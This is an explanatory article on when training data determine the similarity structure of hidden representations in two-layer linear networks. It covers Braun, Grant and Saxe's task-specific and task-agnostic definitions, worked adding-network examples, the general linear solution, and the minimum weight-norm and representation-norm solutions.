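# Task-specific and task-agnostic hidden representations: when training data fix a neural network's similarity structure

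## Hidden layers, similarity matrices and the two definitions

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, and most networks then apply a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the pattern of activity an input produces in them is its hidden representation. Researchers study hidden representations to learn how a network does its task, and neuroscientists compare them with brain recordings.

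Two networks can give identical outputs for every input even though one places a pair of inputs close together in its hidden layer and the other places them far apart. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out when this can happen and distinguish two kinds of representation. Roughly, a representation is task-agnostic if the similarities among the inputs depend on an arbitrary choice of weights, and task-specific if the training data determine those similarities.

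### The network and its similarity matrix

Most of the exact results concern the two-layer linear network, the simplest network that has a hidden layer at all. A first matrix of weights, W₁, turns the input x (a column of numbers) into hidden activity h = W₁x. A second matrix, the readout W₂, turns the hidden activity into the output:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

There is no nonlinear function between the two matrices, so the function the network computes depends only on their product, W₂W₁. The hidden layer has almost no engineering use, but it is ideal for the present question. Hidden activity depends only on W₁, so one can change it while keeping the function fixed.

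If the columns of a matrix X are the training inputs, then H = W₁X holds the hidden activities, with one column for each input and one row for each hidden unit. The similarity matrix, usually abbreviated in the literature to RSM (representational similarity matrix), is HᵀH, where the raised T means swapping rows and columns. Its entry for inputs a and b is the inner product of their hidden activities, which is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two columns. The inner product is zero when the two activity patterns are perpendicular, and large when they are long and point the same way. The inner product of a pattern with itself is its squared length. The squared distance between two patterns is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product. The matrix therefore determines every length, angle and distance in the hidden layer, but not what each unit does.

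Take a network with two input numbers, two hidden units and one output, whose task is to add the two inputs. The training inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with targets 1, 1 and 2. The laziest solution copies the input into the hidden layer, so that W₁ is the identity matrix, and adds there, with readout (1, 1). Its similarity matrix is:

| | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 0)** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
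| **(0, 1)** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **(1, 1)** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first two inputs are perpendicular, and the third lies halfway between them, at 45° to each.

### Some tools from linear algebra

The size of a matrix here means its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The copying layer above has a squared norm of 2.

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. The three hidden activities in the example form a matrix of rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two.

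Any matrix can be written as a product USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. Applying the matrix to an input splits the input into components along perpendicular directions (the columns of V), multiplies each component by its own non-negative factor (the singular values, on the diagonal of S), and places the results along perpendicular output directions (the columns of U). Braun and colleagues use the compact form, which drops every direction whose factor is zero, so the number of remaining factors equals the rank. The adding task has the 1-by-2 matrix (1, 1), with one singular value, √2, and one input direction, the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. Moving along the other diagonal raises one input and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change.

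A matrix that discards directions has no true inverse. The closest substitute is the pseudo-inverse, VS⁻¹Uᵀ, which reverses the stretching along the directions that survive and returns zero along the rest. For the adding task, the pseudo-inverse is the column (½, ½). Given the output 2, it yields (1, 1), the shortest input vector whose entries sum to 2.

A square matrix R is orthogonal if RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors, and it preserves inner products because (Ra)ᵀ(Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = aᵀb. A tall matrix that satisfies RᵀR = I is called semi-orthogonal. It maps a space into a higher-dimensional one without changing lengths or angles.

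### Equal similarity matrices mean a rotation or reflection

Let H and H′ be two hidden representations of the same inputs, with the same number of hidden units. Their similarity matrices are equal exactly when H′ = RH for some orthogonal matrix R, a classical fact that underlies the subject.

One direction takes a line: if H′ = RH, then H′ᵀH′ = HᵀRᵀRH = HᵀH.

For the other, suppose the two similarity matrices are equal and decompose the first representation as H = USVᵀ. Since UᵀU is the identity, HᵀH = VS²Vᵀ. The similarity matrix therefore retains V and S, and only U has dropped out. Now build the missing factor for the second representation by setting U′ = H′VS⁻¹. Its columns are perpendicular and of unit length, because

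U′ᵀU′ = S⁻¹Vᵀ(H′ᵀH′)VS⁻¹ = S⁻¹S²S⁻¹ = I.

It also follows that H′ = U′SVᵀ. This requires only that H′ send to zero every combination of inputs z that is perpendicular to all the columns of V. For any such z, HᵀHz = 0, so H′ᵀH′z = 0, and the squared length of H′z is therefore zero. The two representations thus share V and S and differ only in U and U′. The columns of U and U′ form equally large sets of perpendicular unit vectors in spaces of the same dimension. We can extend each set to a full set of axes, and some rotation or reflection R carries the first set of axes onto the second. Then RH = RUSVᵀ = U′SVᵀ = H′.

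So saying that the similarity matrix is unique is the same as saying that the representation is unique up to an orthogonal transformation. If one hidden layer is narrower, adding silent units to it makes the widths equal without changing any inner product. The Procrustes distance measures how far two representations are from matching in this sense. It is the distance that remains between two sets of centred responses after one has been rotated and reflected to lie as close as possible to the other. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) relates this distance to decoding.

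Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every possible stimulus. They caution that the activities determine R only on the part of the hidden space they occupy, and that if the tables agree on a finite set of test stimuli, a single R need not work for untested stimuli. In a linear network, the second problem does not arise if the test inputs span the input space, because H′ = RH then implies W₁′ = RW₁, so the same R works for every input.

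### Changing the similarities without changing the function

Take any invertible matrix Q of the right size, multiply the first layer by it, and undo it in the readout:

W₁ → QW₁ and W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged, so no test of inputs and outputs can detect the change. The hidden activity becomes QH, and the similarity matrix becomes HᵀQᵀQH. This equals the old HᵀH only if Q preserves all inner products among the activities. Q must therefore be orthogonal if the activities span the hidden space. If they span only a subspace, Q has to act as a rotation or reflection only on that subspace and can transform the remaining directions in any way that keeps Q invertible.

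Here are three versions of the adding network. The second applies a quarter turn, and the third doubles the first hidden unit and halves the second.

| Version | Hidden activity for (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Readout | Outputs | Angle of (1, 1) to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2 | 45° and 45° |
| Turned | (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1, 1, 2 | 45° and 45° |
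| Stretched | (2, 0), (0, ½), (2, ½) | (½, 2) | 1, 1, 2 | 14° and 76° |

Every unit in the turned network has different activity from the copying network, but the two networks have the same similarity matrix. In the stretched network, the hidden representation of (1, 1) is very similar to that of (1, 0) and almost unrelated to that of (0, 1), although addition treats its two inputs alike. Someone who saw only the hidden layer might well conclude, wrongly, that the network relies mostly on the first number. More extreme cases are possible, because a suitable Q can give the representations of the first two inputs any lengths, and any angle between them other than 0° or 180°.

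In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) recommended that comparisons of networks ignore only rotations, reflections and overall scale, rather than every invertible Q. They proved that a similarity score which ignores every invertible Q cannot tell apart any two representations whose rank equals the number of examples. This can arise in wide layers, which often have more units than there are examples. They also pointed out that Q affects training. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error, makes its fastest progress along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what the network learns first.

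The similarity matrix suits that recommendation. It also spares researchers from matching a model's units to individual neurons or points in a brain scan. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed comparing similarity matrices to avoid this matching. Centred kernel alignment, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks, does much the same with centred activities and scales the agreement between the two matrices to a number from 0 to 1.

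### The two definitions

Braun and colleagues call representations task-agnostic if their "RSM depends on the specific choice of input weights". They call representations task-specific if the training data fully determine the RSM.

Whether a representation is task-specific or task-agnostic depends on which other networks count as equally good solutions. A single network can't be classified by itself, because it has one W₁ and therefore one similarity matrix. If a network only has to fit the three sums, the copying and stretched networks both qualify. Their similarity matrices differ, so the representation is task-agnostic. A further requirement, such as the smallest possible weights or the least hidden activity, can narrow the candidates to networks that share one similarity matrix, which makes the representation task-specific. "Determined by the training data" therefore means determined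 by the data together with some rule for choosing among equally good solutions.

The definitions depend on whether the same training data could have produced different similarities, not on whether the similarity matrix resembles the task. A task-agnostic representation may resemble the task by chance, and a task-specific one may keep much of the inputs' original similarity structure.

### An earlier and looser use of the same words

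Neuroscientists had already used both terms in another sense, tied to the size of a network's weights before training. If these weights are large, the first layer changes little, the readout does most of the learning, and the hidden layer remains roughly a random projection of the input. Researchers call this lazy learning. If the weights are small, the first layer reorganises to suit the task, which they call rich learning. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) note in *From Lazy to Rich* that small weights can also produce lazy learning if the layers differ enough in scale.

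Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, applied the distinction to a choice that depends on context. Thirty-two people decided whether to plant pictured trees. The right answer depended on how leafy the tree was in one context and how branchy it was in the other. Networks learned a simplified version in which they judged blobs by horizontal or vertical position. Lazy networks kept the stimuli in the grid they had formed at the input, which Flesch and colleagues call a task-agnostic representation. Rich networks compressed the irrelevant feature in each context and put the two contexts on perpendicular planes, which they call task-specific. The rich networks learned up to ten times more slowly but tolerated noisy inputs better. In the human brain scans, activity in early visual cortex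 followed mainly the branchiness of the tree in both contexts, while activity in prefrontal and parietal areas fitted the perpendicular planes. Recordings from one of two macaques on a comparable task also fitted the planes, but the other animal's neurons followed mostly a single feature.

In this usage, "task-agnostic" means that the hidden layer preserves the layout of the inputs, which is different from depending on arbitrary weights. *When Representations Align* (2024) comes closer to the strict sense. It reports that with large starting weights, the final distance between two inputs depends on the input structure and the random starting values, whereas with small ones it depends on the structure of the inputs and outputs. But the dependence on random values can be slight. If the entries of a linear first layer are independent random numbers with mean zero, the average of W₁ᵀW₁ is a multiple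 of the identity, so the average similarity matrix is a multiple of XᵀX, the similarity matrix of the raw inputs. In a very wide layer, almost every draw of weights comes close to that average, so the network is task-agnostic in the looser sense even though the particular draw barely affects its similarities. In the stretched adding network, by contrast, the similarities depend on an arbitrary choice of weights and do not preserve the layout of the inputs.

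## A linear network that only has to fit its data

The weakest requirement for a two-layer linear network is that its error on the training examples be as small as possible. Braun and colleagues call any pair of weight matrices that meets this requirement a general linear solution, and the set of all such pairs the solution manifold.

Braun and colleagues' smallest illustration is a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, trained on a single example. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and the target is 1. If the input weights are a and b and the readout weight is c, the output is ca, so the network solves the task whenever ca = 1. The weight b can take any value because its input is zero. The solutions form a curved surface in the three-dimensional space of weights. The similarity matrix has a single entry, the hidden unit's squared activity a², which can be any positive number.

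### Why every local minimum is global

Training minimises the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the outputs and the targets. Let Y hold the targets as columns, in the same order as the inputs in X, and let P be the number of examples. The error depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁. If that product can take any value, the problem is ordinary linear regression, and setting the derivative with respect to the product to zero gives

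W₂W₁Σxx = Σyx

Here Σxx = XXᵀ/P contains the average product of each pair of input numbers, and Σyx = YXᵀ/P contains the average product of each target number and each input number.

The rank of W₂W₁ cannot exceed the number of hidden units, so the product can equal any matrix of its size only if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. Braun and colleagues assume this throughout and say that such a network has no bottleneck.

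Even then the error is not a convex function of the weights. In a network with one unit per layer, W₁ = W₂ = 1 and W₁ = W₂ = −1 both give the product 1, but the point halfway between them gives 0. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, nevertheless proved that every local minimum, a point with no better neighbours, has the lowest error the network can achieve. Their proof holds for linear networks of any depth without a bottleneck, provided the error is a convex and differentiable function of the output, and it needs no assumptions about the data.

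The proof for two layers is short. Let G be the derivative of the error with respect to the product W₂W₁. At a local minimum, the derivatives with respect to W₁ and W₂ are zero, so W₂ᵀG = 0 and GW₁ᵀ = 0. We want to show that G = 0. Suppose the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input (the other case follows by transposing everything).

If W₁ sends no input except zero to zero, then GW₁ᵀ = 0 already forces G = 0. Otherwise W₁ loses some input direction, and its outputs cannot fill the hidden space. There is then a hidden direction u, of unit length, that is perpendicular to all of them. Add a small matrix δwuᵀ to the readout, where w is any output vector and δ a small number. Since uᵀW₁ = 0, the product W₂W₁ stays the same, and so does the error. The altered network is so close to the original that it is a local minimum too, and its derivatives also vanish:

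(W₂ + δwuᵀ)ᵀG = 0

Subtracting W₂ᵀG = 0 leaves δuwᵀG = 0, so wᵀG = 0. This holds for every w, so G = 0. Because the error is convex in the product, a zero derivative with respect to the product means a global minimum. The proof relies on changing the weights without changing any output, which is a small instance of the freedom discussed here.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach a minimum. If both matrices are zero, all the derivatives are zero too, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves, although the network has learned nothing. This point is a saddle, from which the error decreases in some directions. The theorem also requires a differentiable error function. Laurent and von Brecht construct a two-layer counterexample using an error function with a kink. The result may not hold for nonlinear networks, as the title of *Small nonlinearities in activation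 functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) indicates. That paper also proves that wide enough linear networks have only global minima and saddle points.

The oldest result of this kind is for networks with a bottleneck. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) recounts that Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that, under some conditions on the data, every local minimum is global in a two-layer linear network whose input and output are equally wide and whose hidden layer is narrower. Under those conditions, such a network cannot satisfy W₂W₁Σxx = Σyx and can only find the best map of limited rank.

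### Relevant, irrelevant and unobserved directions

Regression yields the fitted map ΣyxΣxx⁺, where the raised plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse. Write its compact singular value decomposition as USVᵀ. Braun and colleagues use it to divide the input space into three perpendicular parts:

- Relevant directions, which the columns of V span, occur in the training inputs and affect the fitted output.
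- Irrelevant directions occur in the training inputs but have no effect on the fitted output.
- Unobserved directions are perpendicular to every training input.

We can give the adding network from the previous section a third input number that is zero in every training example. The inputs are now (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), with the same targets 1, 1 and 2. The direction (1, 1, 0) is relevant, (1, −1, 0) is irrelevant because it leaves the sum unchanged, and (0, 0, 1) is unobserved.

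Each part has a projection, a matrix that keeps an input's component in that part and removes the rest. If the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors that span the training inputs, the three projections are Pᵣ = VVᵀ, Pᵢ = AAᵀ − VVᵀ and Pᵤ = I − AAᵀ.

### The general solution, term by term

Braun and colleagues show that every general linear solution has the form

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

W₂ = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺)

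The leading terms perform the task. Vᵀ extracts the relevant components of the input, √S stretches each by the square root of its singular value, and Q places the results in the hidden layer. Q⁺ then undoes Q, the other √S stretches each component by the same factor again, and U produces the output. Q can be any matrix with one row per hidden unit, one column per relevant direction, and linearly independent columns. It need not be square, unlike the invertible Q of the previous section. The hidden directions that Q reaches form what Braun and colleagues call the core.

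Γ₁ maps the irrelevant input directions into the hidden layer, and Γ₂ maps the unobserved ones. Γ₂ is entirely free because no training input has an unobserved component. Γ₃ is also free. The matrix HH⁺ projects onto the part of the hidden space that the training activities occupy, so Γ₃(I − HH⁺) acts only on directions in which the training inputs produce no activity.

Γ₁ needs more care, since irrelevant inputs do occur in training and may land in the core, where the readout would mistake them for relevant ones. The term Ψ cancels this interference:

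Ψ = −U√S Q⁺Γ₁Pᵢ[(I − QQ⁺)Γ₁Pᵢ]⁺

The matrix QQ⁺ projects onto the core, so the expression in square brackets gives the effect that irrelevant inputs have outside the core. Its pseudo-inverse recovers the irrelevant input from this effect. The factors to its left compute the false output that this input causes through the core, and the minus sign subtracts it.

Suppose the first hidden unit of the two-input adding network computes the sum x₁ + x₂, and the readout is (1, 0). Adding the irrelevant difference x₁ − x₂ to the first unit makes it compute 2x₁. If the second unit computes the difference alone, the correction Ψ is (0, −1), the readout becomes (1, −1), and the output is still 2x₁ − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + x₂. The hidden activities for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are now (2, 1), (0, −1) and (2, 0), so the activity for (0, 1) is perpendicular to the activity for (1, 1). If the second unit always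 output zero, the readout would receive only 2x₁, and no correction could recover the sum.

Braun and colleagues express this limit as a requirement that the irrelevant inputs occupy at least as many dimensions outside the core as inside it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one irrelevant direction lies wholly inside the core and another wholly outside, the counts are equal, but the activity outside carries no information about the direction inside, so the readout cannot use it to cancel that direction's effect on the output. The exact requirement is that any combination of training inputs whose hidden activities sum to zero must also have fitted outputs that sum to zero.

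The formula also covers solutions that multiplying by an invertible matrix can't reach, because such a multiplication preserves rank and solutions can differ in rank. The copying network's hidden activities have rank 2. A network whose first hidden unit computes the sum and whose second is silent also adds correctly, but its hidden activities have rank 1, and it gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same hidden activity.

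### Least-squares solutions

General linear solutions agree on the training data but can differ elsewhere. In the adding task with three inputs, the overall map can be (1, 1, z) for any number z, because the third input is always zero in training. In general the map is

W₂W₁ = USVᵀ + ZPᵤ

where Z is arbitrary. The two terms act on perpendicular parts of the input space, so the squared norm of the map is the sum of their squared norms. It is smallest when ZPᵤ = 0. Braun and colleagues call the solutions that achieve this least-squares solutions. They all compute the same function, USVᵀ, on every possible input. In the example, they ignore the third input.

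This extra condition does nothing to restrict the hidden activities on the training data. Take any general linear solution and replace W₁ with W₁AAᵀ, which removes its response to unobserved directions. The training inputs have no component in those directions, so every hidden activity stays the same. The overall map, however, is now USVᵀ, so the new network is a least-squares solution. For both kinds of solution, therefore,

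H = Q√S VᵀX + Γ₁PᵢX

with the same choices of Q and Γ₁. The similarity matrix HᵀH contains the inner products of the relevant parts with each other, those of the irrelevant parts with each other, and two cross terms. The relevant parts enter through QᵀQ, which can stretch and skew them, and Γ₁ can add almost anything on top. The function is unique, but the representation is task-agnostic.

A least-squares network's hidden layer may respond to unobserved inputs, so long as they have no effect on the output. Braun and colleagues add a further readout term, Φ, which cancels the effect of unobserved inputs whose hidden activity has a component in the span of the training activities. They permit this only if those inputs also produce enough activity outside that span, which is stricter than necessary. In the contaminated adding network with readout (1, −1), a third input that raises both hidden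 units equally has no effect on the output, although the training activities already span the whole hidden space, so no activity can fall outside it. The extra restriction doesn't affect similarities among the training inputs.

### An example with two inputs and two outputs

The following task has no irrelevant or unobserved directions, so all the freedom comes from Q. The two training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the targets come from a fixed matrix W. Listing matrices row by row:

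X = [[1, 0], [0, 2]], W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], Y = WX = [[2, 2], [1, 4]]

The targets are the columns of Y, (2, 1) and (2, 4). Since X is invertible, the data determine the function, so W₂W₁ must equal W. With two hidden units, any invertible W₁ fits the data if W₂ = WW₁⁻¹.

The table below gives four such solutions. Its last column shows the cosine similarity of the two hidden activities, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the activities point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

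| First layer W₁ | Readout W₂ | Similarity matrix | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | [[1, 0], [0, 4]] | 0 |
| [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[5, 8], [8, 20]] | 0.8 |
| [[1, −0.3], [0, 0.4]] | [[2, 4], [1, 5.75]] | [[1, −0.6], [−0.6, 1]] | −0.6 |
| [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.005]] | [[2, 0], [1, 300]] | [[1, 1], [1, 1.0001]] | 0.99995 |

Both networks compute W. The first copies the input into its hidden layer and applies W in the readout, while the second applies W in its first layer and copies the result to the output in its readout.

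The first layer has four free numbers. A rotation accounts for one, and the other three match the three independent entries of a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix. As in the adding network, the two activities can have any lengths and directions as long as they do not lie on a single line through the origin. If they did, a linear readout would put the outputs on such a line too, but (2, 4) is not a multiple of (2, 1). When the activities almost lie on one such line, the readout has to magnify a tiny difference between them, which is why the last row has a weight of 300.

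### A hidden layer in the shape of an elephant

Braun and colleagues use a larger task to show how far this freedom extends. A network learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy, which is a full binary tree with 16 leaves and therefore 31 nodes. Each item's input is a vector of 16 random numbers, so the inputs contain no hint of the hierarchy. The target has one entry per node, which is 1 if the item falls under that node and 0 if it does not. A pea, for example, has ones for "alive", "plant" and "veg" and zeros for "animal" and "bird".

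The network has 16 hidden units, so its hidden activities form a 16-by-16 grid with a row for each unit and a column for each item. Braun and colleagues drew an elephant on that grid. They set the first layer by regression so that the hidden activities approximated the drawing, computed a starting readout in a similar way, and ran gradient descent on both layers until the network solved the task. The elephant was still visible after training, and the similarity matrix had considerable structure that came from the drawing and was unrelated to the hierarchy of the items.

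This works because sixteen random vectors of length 16 are almost certainly linearly independent, so the first layer can give the items any hidden activities. Only the readout limits which activities will work. In a full tree each item has its own node, so no item's target is a combination of the others' targets, and its hidden activity can't be a combination of theirs either. A drawing with a blank column would break this rule, because the item in that column would have no activity to read. Changing the shading slightly fixes this, but the readout then needs large weights.

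The demonstration shows which solutions can fit the data, not which ones training usually produces. Gradient descent began from weights that already encoded the elephant, and Braun and colleagues do not claim that a network would find such a solution by itself. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) had already identified a condition that rules it out. Any two linear networks that solve a task optimally with the smallest possible weights have identical similarity structures, but networks with larger weights need not.

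### What the data still require

The data put two constraints on the similarity matrix, and both follow from linearity. First, if a linear combination of training inputs is zero, the same combination of their hidden activities must be zero. In the adding task, (1, 0) plus (0, 1) minus (1, 1) is zero, so the hidden activity for (1, 1) is the sum of those for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Second, if a linear combination of hidden activities is zero, the same combination of the fitted outputs must be zero, because the readout is linear.

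Any table of inner products that satisfies these two rules and has rank no greater than the number of hidden units belongs to some general linear solution. We can construct such a solution by factoring the table as HᵀH and setting W₁ = HX⁺ and W₂ = ŶH⁺, where Ŷ holds the fitted outputs. The first rule ensures that W₁X = H, and the second ensures that W₂H = Ŷ.

The second rule means that the hidden layer must keep the relevant directions linearly readable, not just distinguish the inputs. If the hidden activities in the two-input example were (1, 0) and (3, 0), a lookup table could return the right target for each, but a linear readout could not, because its output for the second input would have to be three times its output for the first. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) measures the information in a representation by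 how much it helps a restricted class of predictors, such as linear ones. Under this measure, how similar two representations are depends on the class. The first two networks in the table differ when we compare angles, but they are equivalent when we allow any linear map, because an invertible matrix turns either set of activities into the other.

Almudévar and Ortega also prove that two representations with the same information about the input are functionally similar for every task that is a fixed function of the input. But Braun and colleagues stress that identical representations can support different functions. If the hidden layer copies the input, a readout equal to W solves the two-input task and an identity readout reproduces the input, yet the similarity matrix is the same in both cases. The results are compatible because Almudévar and Ortega consider what the best possible readout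 could extract, not what the network computes with the readout it has, as Braun and colleagues do. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) call the separation of function and representation in both directions a double dissociation and extend it to nonlinear networks.

An observer who sees only the hidden layer can therefore rule out some functions, because two inputs with the same hidden activity must produce the same output. Different hidden activities, however, don't imply different outputs. In the copying network, the activities for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both inputs produce the output 1.

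## The same network with the smallest weights or the smallest activity

Fitting the data barely constrains the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network, because the readout can correct for nearly anything the first layer does. Some corrections require large weights, however. In the task with two inputs and two outputs, the network whose hidden activities almost lay on one line needed a readout weight of 300. A preference for small weights or weak activity rules out such networks, and Braun and colleagues show that the remaining networks all have the same similarity matrix.

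This section covers two selection rules, which are ways of picking among solutions that fit the data equally well. ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm of a matrix A.

- A minimum weight-norm solution is a general linear solution with the smallest possible ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the sum of the squared weights in both layers.
- A minimum representation-norm solution is a general linear solution with the smallest possible ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², the sum of the squared hidden activities on the training inputs and the squared readout weights.

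The minimum weight-norm rule resembles weight decay, a common practice that adds a penalty on squared weights to the training error. The minimum representation-norm rule counts first-layer weights only through the activity they cause. A weight on an input value that is always small therefore adds little to the representation norm, and one on a value that is always zero adds nothing.

### Why the layers share each singular value equally

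Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input weight is a, the readout weight is c, and the task requires ca = s for some positive number s. Since (a − c)² cannot be negative,

a² + c² ≥ 2ac = 2s

The two sides are equal only when a = c, so the sum of the squared weights is smallest when both weights are √s or both are −√s. If s is 4, the squares of the weights 2 and 2 add up to 8, while the squares of 1 and 4 add up to 17.

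The same argument works for matrices. Let W = USVᵀ be the least-squares map. The columns of W₁V are the hidden activities that the relevant input directions produce. The columns of W₂ᵀU are the hidden patterns from which the readout produces the corresponding output directions. Both matrices have one column for each singular value, so we can subtract one from the other and expand the squared norm:

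‖W₁V − W₂ᵀU‖² = ‖W₁V‖² + ‖W₂ᵀU‖² − 2 tr(UᵀW₂W₁V)

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Every general linear solution has W₂W₁ = USVᵀ + ZPᵤ. The term ZPᵤ acts only on unobserved directions, so it vanishes when multiplied by V, and UᵀW₂W₁V = S. The left-hand side cannot be negative, which means that ‖W₁V‖² + ‖W₂ᵀU‖² is at least 2 tr S. Multiplying by V or U keeps only part of each weight matrix and cannot increase its norm. Therefore

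‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² ≥ 2 tr S

No solution can have a smaller sum of squared weights than twice the sum of the singular values. To reach this bound, a network must meet three conditions. The first layer must ignore everything except the relevant directions, the readout must produce nothing outside the output directions in U, and W₁V must equal W₂ᵀU. Call this shared matrix K. Then KᵀK = UᵀW₂W₁V = S, so the columns of K are perpendicular and their squared lengths are the singular values. Dividing each column by its length gives a matrix R with RᵀR = I, and the weights are

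W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ

Any R with perpendicular columns of unit length reaches the bound, so only R remains free. The general solution had Q instead, which could stretch and skew the hidden layer arbitrarily. The rule also removes the terms for irrelevant and unobserved inputs and the arbitrary map Z, although it isn't stated in terms of the overall function. Braun and colleagues derive the same weights with Lagrange multipliers, the standard calculus method for minimising under a constraint.

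In the adding task with two inputs, the least-squares map (1, 1) has one singular value, √2, so the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 2√2, or about 2.83. One network reaches this minimum with a first hidden unit that computes 0.84(x₁ + x₂), a readout weight of 1.19 on that unit, and an inactive second unit. The copying network has a sum of 4. Its two layers have equal squared norms, but its sum is larger than the minimum because it also uses weights to represent the difference between the inputs, which the task doesn't need.

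The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) gives the general result that penalising the squared weights of a two-layer linear network amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of the map it computes.

### Balanced layers

At a minimum weight-norm solution, W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ both equal RSRᵀ. Their difference, W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, is the network's imbalance, and a network with zero imbalance is balanced. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) prove in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* that among all ways of writing a matrix as a product of two others, the balanced ones are exactly those with the smallest norm.

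Half of their proof uses the reparametrisation that multiplies W₁ by an invertible Q and W₂ by its inverse. If the weights already have the smallest norm, no Q can reduce it, so the imbalance, which is the derivative of ½‖QW₁‖² + ½‖W₂Q⁻¹‖² with respect to Q at Q = I, must be zero. The copying network for addition has an imbalance with zeros on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so a suitable Q can reduce the norm of its weights.

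Weight decay also removes imbalance. *Geometry of Factored Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2017) shows that every critical point of the penalised error, including every saddle, is balanced. To see why, let G be the derivative of the training error with respect to the product W₂W₁, and let the penalty be λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. At a critical point

W₂ᵀG + λW₁ = 0 and GW₁ᵀ + λW₂ = 0

Multiplying the left-hand equation by W₁ᵀ on the right gives W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ = −λW₁W₁ᵀ, and multiplying the other by W₂ᵀ on the left gives W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ = −λW₂ᵀW₂, so W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. A penalty of fixed strength also moves the overall map away from the best fit, so the minimum of the penalised loss approaches a minimum weight-norm solution only as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Whether training without a penalty reaches such a solution depends on the starting weights.

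### The smallest activity

For the minimum representation-norm rule, the derivation needs only a change of letters. Every general linear solution produces the same fitted outputs on the training data, Ŷ = WX, so W₂H = Ŷ. Let the compact singular value decomposition of Ŷ be MNOᵀ. Putting H in place of W₁ and Ŷ in place of W, the same steps give

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² ≥ 2 tr N

with equality only if H = R√N Oᵀ and W₂ = M√N Rᵀ. Again R is any matrix with perpendicular columns of unit length. The first layer that produces these activities is

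W₁ = R√N OᵀX⁺ + Γ₂Pᵤ

The last term, the response to unobserved inputs, stays arbitrary because it causes no activity during training. In the adding task with a third input that is always zero, a minimum weight-norm solution must ignore the third input. A minimum representation-norm solution may respond to it in any way, and the response may reach the output. The minimum weight-norm rule therefore fixes the similarities among all possible inputs, while the minimum representation-norm rule fixes them only among combinations of the training inputs.

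Squared activities and squared weights are different kinds of quantity, but their relative scale in the sum hardly affects the result. Minimising ‖H‖² + c‖W₂‖² for a positive number c multiplies every entry of the similarity matrix by √c and leaves all the angles unchanged.

The rule is also connected to the shape of the error surface. Ding and colleagues study flat minima, around which the error rises slowly. They measure flatness by the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, with a correction for the different sizes of the two layers. For linear regression, their formula reduces to ‖H‖² plus a constant times ‖W₂‖². The flattest solutions are therefore minimum representation-norm solutions, apart from that constant. Flatness is one reason to expect such solutions in networks with noisy weights.

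### The two similarity matrices

In both cases the matrix R cancels from HᵀH because RᵀR = I. Braun and colleagues write the results in terms of singular vectors, as ONOᵀ for minimum representation-norm solutions and XᵀVSVᵀX for minimum weight-norm solutions. Matrix square roots make them easier to read. The square root of a table of inner products is the one symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues that gives the table when multiplied by itself. Since ŶᵀŶ = ON²Oᵀ and WᵀW = VS²Vᵀ, the similarity matrices are:

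- Minimum representation-norm: (ŶᵀŶ)^½
- Minimum weight-norm: Xᵀ(WᵀW)^½X

The Gram matrix of the fitted outputs, ŶᵀŶ, contains the inner product of every pair of outputs. The minimum representation-norm similarities are its square root, so the inputs affect them only by limiting which outputs the network can fit. In the minimum weight-norm formula, the inputs appear explicitly on both sides.

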